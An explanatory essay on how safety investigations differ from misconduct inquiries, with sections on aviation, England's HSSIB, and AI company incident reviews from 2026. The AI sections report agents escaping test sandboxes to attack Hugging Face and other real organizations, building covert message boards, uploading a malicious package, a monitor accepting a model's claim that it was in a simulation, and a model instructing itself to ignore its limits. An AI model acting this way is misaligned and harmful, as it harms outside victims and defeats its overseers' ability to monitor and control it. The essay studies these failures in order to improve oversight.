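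One interview cannot easily serve both to find causes and to assign blame. For a misconduct finding to be fair, the accused must be able to see and challenge the evidence, as Popovic finally did before his appeal panel. But a nurse who describes her own mistake, or her manager's, needs to know that the manager will not read what she said. The *Garrity* rule would not reassure her, because her employer could still act on her answers.

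| | Misconduct inquiry | Safety investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did this person break a rule? | Why did this happen? |
| Conclusion | A finding about a person, to a standard of proof | Causes and contributing factors |
| Witness statements | The accused can normally see and contest them | The strongest systems keep them from employers and regulators |
| Result | A penalty or a clearance | Recommendations to whoever can remove the cause |

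### The aviation model

Aviation has the best-known version of this system, and people who call for an AI accident investigator usually have it in mind. Its basic rule, in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, is that preventing accidents and incidents is the "sole objective" of an investigation, as quoted in SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022). The annex does not stop anyone from suing an airline or prosecuting a pilot, but the *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, says that proceedings to apportion blame or liability must be separate from the safety investigation. The annex also restricts what governments may do with witness statements and cockpit recordings, although a designated authority can release them if it decides the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations.

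The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation, and the countries of the airline and the manufacturer can send representatives. A country that lost citizens can send an expert to visit the scene and see the facts that investigators release, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*.

In the United States, the lead investigator is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Congress created it in 1967 with administrative ties to the Department of Transportation and made it fully separate in 1975. The department includes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control, so an investigator who worked for the transport secretary would often have to criticize the secretary's staff. The president appoints the board's five members, with Senate confirmation, and by statute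 can remove them only for cause. That protection may not survive a legal challenge after *Slaughter*.

#### The companies as parties

The NTSB is too small to employ experts on every engine and flight computer, so it invites organizations whose staff or products were involved in an accident to join the investigation as "parties". After an airline crash, these typically include the airline, the manufacturers and the pilots' union, and the FAA always takes part. Each party supplies technical specialists, who work in groups under an NTSB investigator and help establish the facts. Parties cannot send lawyers or take part in the board's analysis, but they can submit their own proposed conclusions.

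The obvious objection is that the parties have a lot to lose. An engineer who knows exactly how a valve can fail may work for the company that the victims' families will sue over that failure. He could steer his group towards a finding of pilot error without lying, by suggesting some tests and not others. The families have the opposite interest, but they cannot be parties.

Rival parties provide some protection. If the manufacturer blames the crew, the pilots' union has the motive and expertise to object. This works less well when only one company understands the technology. The NTSB can also punish a party that breaks the rules. In June 2024, after Boeing gave reporters unreleased details about the investigation of a door panel that blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, the NTSB cut off the company's access to investigative information but let it remain a party.

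#### Facts first, causes later

Annex 13 separates the early publication of facts from later findings of cause. *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a flowchart from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, sets out the stages. Investigators issue a preliminary report of factual information within 30 days. They later send a draft final report to the countries involved for comment, and should publish the final report within 12 months. If it is late, they publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident.

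This lets investigators correct rumours early without committing to an explanation before laboratory tests are finished. They can also recommend urgent changes at any point.

One example is the NTSB's investigation of the collision between an American Airlines jet and a US Army helicopter near Reagan National Airport in Washington, which killed 67 people. The NTSB's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* dates the collision to 29 January 2025. The NTSB made its first recommendations that year, long before it determined the cause. In response, the FAA closed part of a helicopter route near the airport, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*.

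The board adopted its final report about a year after the collision. Controllers had felt "overwhelmed" by the traffic that night, and the board found that the workload had reduced their awareness of where aircraft were. The Eno Center notes that the board attributed this to the limits of the airport's system, not to any one controller's failings. Misconduct investigators would have had to decide whether a particular controller had neglected their duty, and their decision would not have changed the traffic the next controller faced.

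The NTSB cannot make anyone follow its advice. According to WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026), the final report contained 75 findings and 50 recommendations, and six months later the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained that the country was no closer to fixing many of the serious safety gaps.

#### Limits on use in court

Federal law bars lawyers from using any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil suit for damages. Without this rule, a sentence about the probable cause could be worth millions of dollars to one party, and the parties would have even more reason to fight over the wording.

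But the rule covers only the board's report, so lawyers can still use the investigators' factual reports, and the NTSB usually publishes records of its interviews. A pilot who tells the NTSB that he misread an instrument should expect his employer and the victims' lawyers to find out. The American system therefore protects the board's conclusions better than the witnesses who talk to its investigators. The English health service protects witnesses much more strongly.

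### How long final reports take

Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB, 2026) reports that its ten full investigation reports in 2025 took an average of 11.7 months. That would just meet aviation's 12-month target, but the average covers only the few cases that passed RAIB's screening. The branch received 488 notifications that year, made 54 preliminary examinations and opened 16 full investigations, or about one for every 30 notifications. It also opened six more full investigations than it finished. If that continues, its backlog will grow and later reports will probably take longer.

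Counts of finished reports can mislead too. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) published 198 final reports in 2025, but its *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2026) shows that only 16 were field investigations, while 49 were investigations by correspondence and 133 relied on records alone. The average duration for all 198 would be a very poor guide to how long a major crash investigation takes, just as quick dismissals distort the averages of misconduct offices.

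The NTSB's year-long collision investigation was a high-profile case and may not be typical. The statute reproduced in OpenJurist's *49 USC 1117* requires the NTSB to tell Congress each year which investigations have overrun their expected time and why. NTSB's *DRAFT FY 2026–2030 Strategic Plan* (2026) sets a goal of reducing the average time to deliver safety findings by the end of fiscal 2028. The agency will have to do this with fewer people, since NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission* puts its staff at 416 in September 2025, down from 445 in fiscal 2024.

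These figures do not show that safety investigations are faster than misconduct investigations. On average, New York's police complaint board took less than two months longer to complete a full investigation than the rail investigators did. The bigger difference is that staged reporting lets others act before a safety investigation ends. The FAA could close a helicopter route based on early facts, whereas an employer normally has to wait for a finding before it can discipline anyone.

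### The English health safety investigator

The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB) began work in 2017 as part of the NHS Trust Development Authority, one of the bodies that ran the National Health Service (NHS) in England. Its founders modelled it on accident investigators in other industries, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026). It had no statutory power to compel evidence, and no statute protected what witnesses told it. At one stage the government planned to let hospital trusts use HSIB's powers to investigate themselves. HSJ's *HSIB chief rejects plan for trusts to investigate themselves* reports that HSIB's chief investigator rejected the plan.

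HSSIB replaced it on 1 October 2023, under the Health and Care Act 2022.

| | HSIB, 2017 to 2023 | HSSIB, since October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | A branch inside an NHS body | A separate statutory body |
| Access to evidence | Relied on cooperation | Can enter premises and demand documents and other evidence |
| Witness statements | No statutory protection | The law prohibits disclosure, with limited exceptions |
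| Individual maternity cases | Investigated them | The Care Quality Commission took them over |

The protection that the NHS calls "safe space" covers witness statements and other material that HSSIB gathers in its investigations. To obtain any of it, employers and regulators have to persuade the High Court that the interests of justice outweigh the damage that disclosure would do to safety investigations. HSSIB's reports do not name people or organizations.

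#### Output and duration

HSSIB published 19 investigation reports in the year to March 2025, according to Patient Safety Learning's *HSSIB annual report and accounts 2024/25*. The following year it published 16 and began 16 investigations. Comparing these totals with HSIB's would be unfair because HSIB also investigated many individual maternity cases.

Recommendations are even harder to count. HSSIB (2026) lists 20 for the year to March 2026. Benneyworth told a parliamentary committee in June 2026 that HSSIB had made 39 since it began. Three weeks later, an opposition spokesperson put the total at 56 in the debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59* (2026). Patient Safety Learning's summary gives 310 for the year to March 2025 alone. The 310 probably includes lesser suggestions to local organizations, since Benneyworth said all 39 went to national bodies.

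HSSIB's summary of its latest annual report doesn't give the average length of an investigation, so readers can't tell from it whether the new powers made investigations faster. If HSSIB published the average number of investigations open at a time, readers could use Little's law to estimate the average length roughly, by dividing that number by the number finished per year. HSSIB started 16 investigations and finished 16 in the year, so an average of 16 open would imply about a year each, and 24 would imply 18 months.

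The evidence on candour is also thin. Benneyworth told the committee that trust was growing and that organizations now invite her investigators in. But she was arguing against a merger, and she could not say what the same witnesses would have told HSIB. She also cited a century of air accident investigation to support protecting witnesses, but better aircraft and training have also made flying safer.

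#### The plan to move it again

In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended transferring HSSIB's functions to the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health providers and can prosecute them. Ministers accepted this and put it in the Health Bill of 2026. They argued that patients and staff faced more than 70 channels for giving feedback, that HSSIB was too isolated to have much effect, and that providers would pay more attention to recommendations from their regulator. The investigators would work as a separate unit inside the CQC, and safe space would continue.

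The objections concerned trust and independence. Benneyworth warned that the bill as first drafted would let "connected individuals", possibly anyone working at the CQC, see protected material. Even if none of them looked at it, a nurse who received an email from a CQC address might assume she was talking to the regulator. The investigators would also find it hard to criticize the CQC, although bad regulation may be one cause of harm to patients. And if the CQC's enforcement staff needed protected evidence, they would have to ask the High Court to order their own organization to release it. HSJ's *CQC warns Health Bill could leave it fighting itself in court* reports that the CQC raised this problem itself.

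As a compromise, Benneyworth suggested giving the unit its own leadership, governance and identity within the CQC, and giving the CQC a legal duty to protect safe space. This might have prevented leaks, but the government also said in its impact assessment that it expected the health secretary to choose the topics of most investigations. HSSIB had until then chosen nearly all of its own topics. *What's in the new Health Bill?*, by the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, concluded that the merger would reduce independence somewhat and that there was no clear case for it.

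The government dropped the plan in October 2026, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026). On 22 October, the Department of Health and Social Care confirmed that the latest proposals preserve HSSIB's current legal status. The bill was still before the House of Lords in mid-November.

### Whether protected statements deny victims accountability

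A family whose child died in a hospital may see safe space as a legal way to hide the truth. A doctor may have told HSSIB exactly what went wrong, but the family cannot read the statement and the report will not name the doctor. Bereaved families in Britain have campaigned for the opposite approach after other disasters. The bill known as the Hillsborough Law would legally require officials to respond openly and honestly, according to The Independent's *Hillsborough Law amendment pulled amid fears over opt-out for spies*.

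Defenders of safe space reply that disciplinary cases can proceed separately, using their own evidence. HSSIB does not replace a hospital's own investigation, and Benneyworth confirmed that HSSIB's work does not stop any regulator from investigating the same events. The law protects what the doctor told HSSIB, but the hospital still has the patient's notes and the doctor's employer can question him.

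Suppose ten members of staff saw a fatal error. Four would tell any investigator, and another four would speak only if the law kept their words from their employer. With that protection, HSSIB hears eight accounts, twice as many as it would without the protection. A disciplinary investigator who interviews the same people hears four, whether or not HSSIB exists. In this example, the family loses no disciplinary evidence because of the protection.

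The example assumes that someone competent runs the disciplinary investigation. Benneyworth acknowledged that local investigations vary in quality, and a hospital that might face a lawsuit has little reason to press its own staff hard. If it investigates badly, the family gets no disciplinary finding, only a safety report without names. HSSIB may also learn where the hospital's investigators should look and be unable to tell them. Safe space is therefore much easier to defend when an independent misconduct investigator is examining the same event.

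### When a safety inquiry must hand a matter over

A safety investigator has to pass a matter on to other authorities when there are signs that someone caused harm deliberately. Annex 13 requires investigators who suspect sabotage or another attack on an aircraft to inform the security authorities immediately. In the United States, if the attorney general decides, after consulting the NTSB's chair, that an intentional criminal act may have caused an accident, the NTSB gives up the lead to the FBI but can continue its own investigation. HSSIB has protocols for escalating criminal matters and significant regulatory concerns.

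The same should apply when a witness lies to the safety investigators or destroys records, because protection exists to encourage honest accounts. A continuing danger is another reason to act quickly. If an interview suggests that a surgeon is operating while drunk, someone with the power to suspend him needs to know that day.

Recklessness is harder to judge. The psychologist James Reason popularized a test for it, which is whether other people with the same training would have done the same thing in the same situation. The mental health staff who ticked the forbidden boxes pass easily because all their colleagues did it too, while the drunk surgeon fails. Many cases fall in between, and a safety investigator who wants to keep witnesses talking may be too slow to refer these cases. Investigators should therefore set the threshold for referral in writing beforehand and explain it to each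 witness before the interview.

If possible, the safety investigator should hand over only the concern itself and any records that existed before the inquiry, such as medical notes or maintenance logs, and the misconduct investigator should then interview the witnesses again. Passing on the original interviews would save time, but future witnesses would hear about it and say less. Prosecutors can take more than a year to decide on a referral, as in Fox's cases, so the safety investigation should continue in the meantime unless it would damage the criminal case.

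## How AI companies investigate their own incidents and staff

When an AI agent breaks into another company's servers, the company running the agent needs a safety investigation to find out why. It may also need a misconduct investigation to decide whether an employee broke a rule, for example by ignoring an alarm or passing on confidential material. OpenAI and Anthropic each investigated break-ins by their own models in the summer of 2026. OpenAI then completed a misconduct investigation and dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on its inquiry into the most serious break-in.

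### Who investigates, and who hears the result

OpenAI handles staff misconduct, employees' concerns about AI safety, and AI safety incidents in three different ways. Its Raising Concerns Policy, issued in January (OpenAI, 2026), covers misconduct and employees' concerns. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and EU rules on advanced AI, covers incidents.

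| Matter | Who looks into it | Who hears the result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff misconduct | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security | Human resources and "the appropriate manager" |
| An employee's AI safety concern | Compliance, with subject experts | Senior leaders, an internal advisory group or a board committee, if Compliance escalates it |
| An AI safety incident | Response teams | The framework's account of the process does not specify |

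In a misconduct case, OpenAI first checks that the investigating team has no conflict of interest. The investigator then gathers documents, interviews the people involved, and agrees on the outcome and any discipline with a manager. OpenAI may tell the board's Audit Committee about serious allegations but does not promise to. It aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives the person who made it an update within 30 days, but its policy sets no deadline for finishing the investigation.

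An AI safety concern gets a more limited review, in which Compliance checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The policy states that this is not a formal investigation. The review could help an employee whose warning never reached senior leaders, but it would do much less for one who thinks those leaders understood a risk and wrongly accepted it.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises employees of AI companies, had criticized an earlier version of the policy. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, and called it the most comprehensive such policy from a leading AI company. But AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance was of the company's lawyers, human resources department and executives. It also found no separate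 procedure for misconduct by senior leaders and no way for an employee who raised a concern to appeal the outcome. OpenAI may have such arrangements without describing them in the policy.

When an incident occurs, OpenAI's response teams determine its cause, scope and impact, and the company then considers whether the law requires it to tell anyone. After the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, OpenAI (2026) said it was reviewing the attack with outside advisers and under the oversight of the board's Safety and Security Committee. This gave the investigators someone to report to above the managers who ran the tests, though OpenAI did not explain what the oversight involved.

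Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review the company conducted with Irregular, an outside firm. The paper does not name the team in charge or the executive it reported to. Irregular had supplied the test environments where the incidents happened, and Anthropic said the environments were left connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Both companies therefore had an interest in how the review explained the failure, although Irregular also knew the environments best.

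### What safety frameworks say about internal audit

Internal auditors can check whether a company follows its own safety rules before something goes wrong, while response teams start work afterwards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked for commitments to such audits, among other commitments, in the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

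Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% each for mentioning a related role. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

The median score for risk governance, which covers audit, the board and decision-making, was 20%. A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, so most companies could improve by adopting practices that others already use.

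The scores measure written commitments, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. A company could score well without keeping its promises, and would score zero despite having good auditors if its framework left them out. The criteria also draw on a scheme by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds some oversight that counts in its favor under these criteria. OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least once a year and to present important changes to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for complying with the EU's rules. But the annual assessment relies on factors that the company's lawyers consider relevant, and the passage describing it does not mention internal auditors.

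### From event to publication

The table gives the main dates for OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and four incidents at Anthropic. "Discovery" is the date the company learned that its own models had broken into someone else's systems.

| Case in 2026 | Event | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Company's publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 10–13 July | 19–20 July | By 21 July | 21 July |
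| Anthropic's first three incidents | April at the earliest | 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | By September | September |

#### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, nine days after an agent had found and shared Hugging Face passwords and keys. On 20 July, investigators connected the agents to the attack, and OpenAI announced its involvement the next day. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible.

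These dates suggest that OpenAI was slow to detect the attack and quick to investigate it. However, OpenAI had already seen several warning signs.

| Date | Warning and response |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, and saw agents reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised another alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
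| 5 July | Staff opened a security incident after an outage, and later rebuilt the affected system |
| 8 July | Agents had regained internet access and rebuilt their message board |

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports the June alert, and the other dates come from OpenAI's account. The first warning came about six weeks before the attack. If we count it as the discovery, OpenAI detected the problem within days of its agents first reaching the internet on 26 May, then took about eight weeks to understand how serious it was.

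One team saw the message board in May, and another led the security response in July. OpenAI says the leaders of that response did not know about the board or what the agents' communication meant. The rebuild accidentally wiped the board, and the company restarted its tests. More monitoring would not have fixed this, because someone still had to warn a person with the authority to stop the tests.

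OpenAI has since changed the default for its most severe alerts. Responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule might have stopped the tests on 27 June, depending on how severe the system would have rated that alert.

The company also ran its current monitoring system on records of the attack and concluded that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but the company had already studied this attack in detail, and a monitor may do worse on an incident nobody has seen before.

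OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, 38 days after the alert. Its investigators could examine training records as well as the attack. They found that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. This supports OpenAI's explanation that agents took greater risks when they could not solve a task. When the report came out, however, the company was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its response to the early warnings.

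#### Anthropic's first three incidents

Anthropic started looking for similar cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and had found three by the next day. In each, its model Claude was asked to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a fictional company's computers. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but it did.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and reached a database containing several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

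Anthropic took between 12 and 16 weeks to discover the earliest of these incidents. It then took three days to start notifying the affected organizations and six to publish. Nearly all the delay was in detection, because nobody was watching these tests closely enough. Anthropic acknowledged that real-time monitoring or a more thorough review of the records could have caught the problem sooner. The two organizations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions either, so a company cannot count on victims to report what its models do.

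#### Discovery by outsiders

One company's disclosure can lead others to check their own records. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's review, and Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI about an incident involving OpenAI's models in another of its tests, according to OpenAI. Irregular was doing its own investigation by then, which probably explains the timing.

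The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, caught another incident through its own security monitoring, which detected unusual data transfers on 28 July during a test of OpenAI's models. The institute contained the activity within about an hour. On 4 August it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet in one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access in that test.

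### Anthropic's search of its own records

In its first review, Anthropic used AI agents to search 141,006 evaluation runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The agents found six runs, about one in 23,500, in which Claude had attacked real organizations. Four of the six involved the same company.

The first review missed a fourth incident because it left out some runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found those runs in August while gathering records for a separate inquiry by METR, an outside evaluator. One of them contained an attack from January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company took six to eight months to find the attack, and did so partly because of METR's upcoming inquiry.

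Detection times leave out incidents that nobody has found yet, just as figures on the length of misconduct cases leave out those still open. In July, Anthropic's longest known delay in detection was less than four months. In August it rose to at least six months, but only because Anthropic had become better at finding old incidents.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged records, about 2% of the total. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

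Finding the four known incidents again was a useful check, but Anthropic already knew what they looked like, so it does not establish how many unfamiliar ones the search would miss. The wider search also makes the rate of attacks look far lower, at seven in 481 million runs, or about one in 69 million, because most of the added records were not tests in which Claude had instructions to attack anything. The rate for cybersecurity tests with internet access is more relevant, but Anthropic's first count of those runs was too low.

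A company that uses Claude to review Claude's records can search far more material than its staff could read. But an AI reviewer can accept a false explanation. Anthropic tested its newer monitors, which look for sabotage and reckless behavior, on the main incidents, and they missed the PyPI attack. Mythos 5 had repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. A human investigator who relied mostly on the suspect's own account might make the same mistake.

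#### A revised explanation

Anthropic made a similar error in its July report. It concluded that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, largely because Claude had written that it believed the targets were simulated.

For its September assessment, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record of the attack and changed the evidence the model could see. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless in pursuing its task. The company could not identify a single root cause in training.

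Anthropic attributed its earlier overconfidence partly to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. It could have published only the facts at first, as aviation investigators do. Announcing the three break-ins on 30 July without an explanation would have been just as useful to the victims.

The revision is some evidence that Anthropic's staff can reach unwelcome conclusions, because a reckless model is more embarrassing for an AI company than a misconfigured test. But the staff also knew that METR would examine the same records, so they had a reason to correct the mistake before someone else did.

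### How soon companies disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic published their July findings within a week of making them. OpenAI was much slower to disclose what it calls the "wiki incident", in which its agents left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a largely abandoned German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), outside researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history and published their findings on 4 September. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behavior.

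OpenAI's leaders had known about the posts for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. If so, part of the delay came from the company's decision not to publish what it knew, rather than from detection and investigation.

Fortune (2026) reported that no US law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. The EU does have rules on serious incidents. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. Under the EU's code of practice for AI companies, as summarized by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a company should first report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on severity. It should then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These reports go to the authorities, so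 the public may not learn of the incident. The Next Web notes that the code's deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit neatly into either category.

In September OpenAI set itself reporting targets of six business days for cases that are ready to disclose and twelve for minor investigations. These equal eight to ten and 16 to 18 calendar days, respectively, depending on the weekday and ignoring holidays. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack two business days after discovery, and Anthropic published its first three incidents four business days after discovery, so both would have met the shorter target.

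The targets would not have helped with the longest delays. They do nothing about incidents that a company hasn't found, such as the one Anthropic overlooked from January to August. They may also do little about incidents that a company would rather keep quiet, since someone inside has to decide when a case is ready to disclose. If the six days start only at that point, a case could wait for weeks and still meet the target. Counting from the first credible report would prevent this, although complicated cases would often miss the deadline.

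OpenAI has also begun to publish less serious cases. By the October dismissals, it had disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behavior found during training or testing. In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions in its own notes to ignore its normal limits.

### The October 2026 dismissals

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on AI safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry, and Balesni had also worked on that inquiry.

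#### The company's account

OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures and broke the company's trust. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports that OpenAI also described a pattern of misconduct, but did not specify what the information was or how they had mishandled it. The Wall Street Journal had reported that they allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

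OpenAI repeated its position on 9 October, after the researchers had published a letter. It said that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company has denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns.

An employer can have good reasons to publish few details about a dismissal. The evidence may be confidential, and a detailed accusation could harm the employee or lead to a lawsuit. But without those details, outsiders cannot assess the finding.

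#### The researchers' account

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies. They wrote that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond what their jobs allowed. Each gave a different account of the conduct in question.

Korbak wrote that the Hugging Face inquiry had no precedent and that the company was making up its policies as it went along. He said OpenAI told him verbally that it dismissed him for his communication with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong and gave him nothing in writing. In his post, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he notes that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI actually dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning.

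Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve that ability. The letter says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

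Wang's case concerned an executive's email account, which she had permission to use for recruiting. The letter says she had asked to have her access removed, but the IT department failed to do so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she told the executive within minutes.

The three also denied leaking details to The Information, a news outlet, about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They said they had no chance to answer a rumored allegation about a board-level memo because nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them.

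Much of the dispute therefore concerns what the rules were and what the researchers were allowed to share. OpenAI says its policies are clear, while the researchers say the company punished conduct that had been normal a month earlier. Someone with access to the written rules, the researchers' messages and any approvals from their managers could probably settle much of this, but the motives of the researchers and of OpenAI would be harder to establish.

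The Raising Concerns Policy does not settle whether OpenAI employees could speak freely to METR. It lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct, but protects staff who report concerns in good faith to outside authorities such as regulators, the police and Congress. METR is a private non-profit that OpenAI had invited in, so an employee's freedom to talk to it depended mainly on what the company had authorized.

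#### Who decided, and whether they could appeal

OpenAI has not publicly identified the investigators or the person who decided to dismiss Korbak. Korbak says the company's head of safety told him in a meeting that OpenAI no longer trusted him. The head of safety therefore seems to have delivered the decision, but may not have made it. Under the company's ordinary procedure, the investigator would have agreed on the outcome with a manager and might have informed the Audit Committee.

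The policy describes no way for employees to appeal a finding of misconduct. AIWI notes that US technology companies typically employ people "at will", which leaves dismissal decisions largely to management. A dismissed employee may still be able to sue for unlawful retaliation, but the court would not necessarily decide whether the investigators got the facts right. Justice Department lawyers, by contrast, can respond to OPR's draft findings and later contest a penalty.

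The researchers gave their account in a letter to the board committee that had overseen the Hugging Face review. They asked OpenAI to honor its promise to bring in outside evaluators, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. They did not ask to be reinstated. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and was still committed to outside evaluators.

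#### Effects on later investigations

Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the dismissals attracted lawmakers' attention, partly because they came so soon after the Hugging Face attack. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that OpenAI also dismissed two researchers in 2024 after an internal investigation into alleged leaks, though it was unclear what they were accused of leaking.

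The researchers warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They have an interest in saying so, and no survey of OpenAI's staff has tested the claim. But even if the company's finding was correct, employees may tell the next outside investigator less than the company would permit if they know only that two people from the Hugging Face inquiry lost their jobs, and not which disclosures were forbidden.

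OpenAI legitimately needs to protect trade secrets and security details during an inquiry, and written permissions would help it do this without discouraging useful witnesses. If it had listed the records Korbak could discuss with METR and named someone to approve anything else, both sides could have checked his messages against the list.

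## Outside investigators admitted by AI companies

METR tests what advanced AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. Donors fund it, while AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them for its research. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI decided what METR could examine, for how long, and how much it could publish. Anthropic made its own agreements with METR in the autumn of 2026, and in November OpenAI admitted a wider group of outside evaluators.

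### METR's framework for incident inquiries

METR published a proposal for outside inquiries on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced its part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR's *Updates*, the proposal covers the questions a thorough investigation should answer, the access it might require and how investigators should share their findings.

Investigators would ask which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they cooperated, and whether they hid anything. They would also ask whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the same models would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted to know whether investigators could trace the behavior to particular training runs, and whether the company's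 planned remedies would reliably fix it.

To answer these questions, METR thought investigators would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior. They would also need complete transcripts (records of each agent's reasoning and actions) and interviews with staff. METR expected a full inquiry to take weeks or months, and suggested that investigators could publish the basic facts sooner if they conducted narrower inquiries.

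### The August inquiry at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed to a narrow inquiry the day after METR published its framework. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR started work at OpenAI that evening with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the inquiry's terms in unusual detail.

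OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July and to seven questions. Six resembled the factual questions in METR's framework. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the agents' behavior. The question was reasonable because the test's developers estimate that agents cannot break into 30–40% of its target programs in the intended way, and an agent with an impossible task has more reason to cheat. A "yes" would also shift some of the blame from OpenAI to those developers.

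The agreement excluded whether the attack was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have done worse, and how training had produced the behavior. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, and the company's own investigation and planned remedies.

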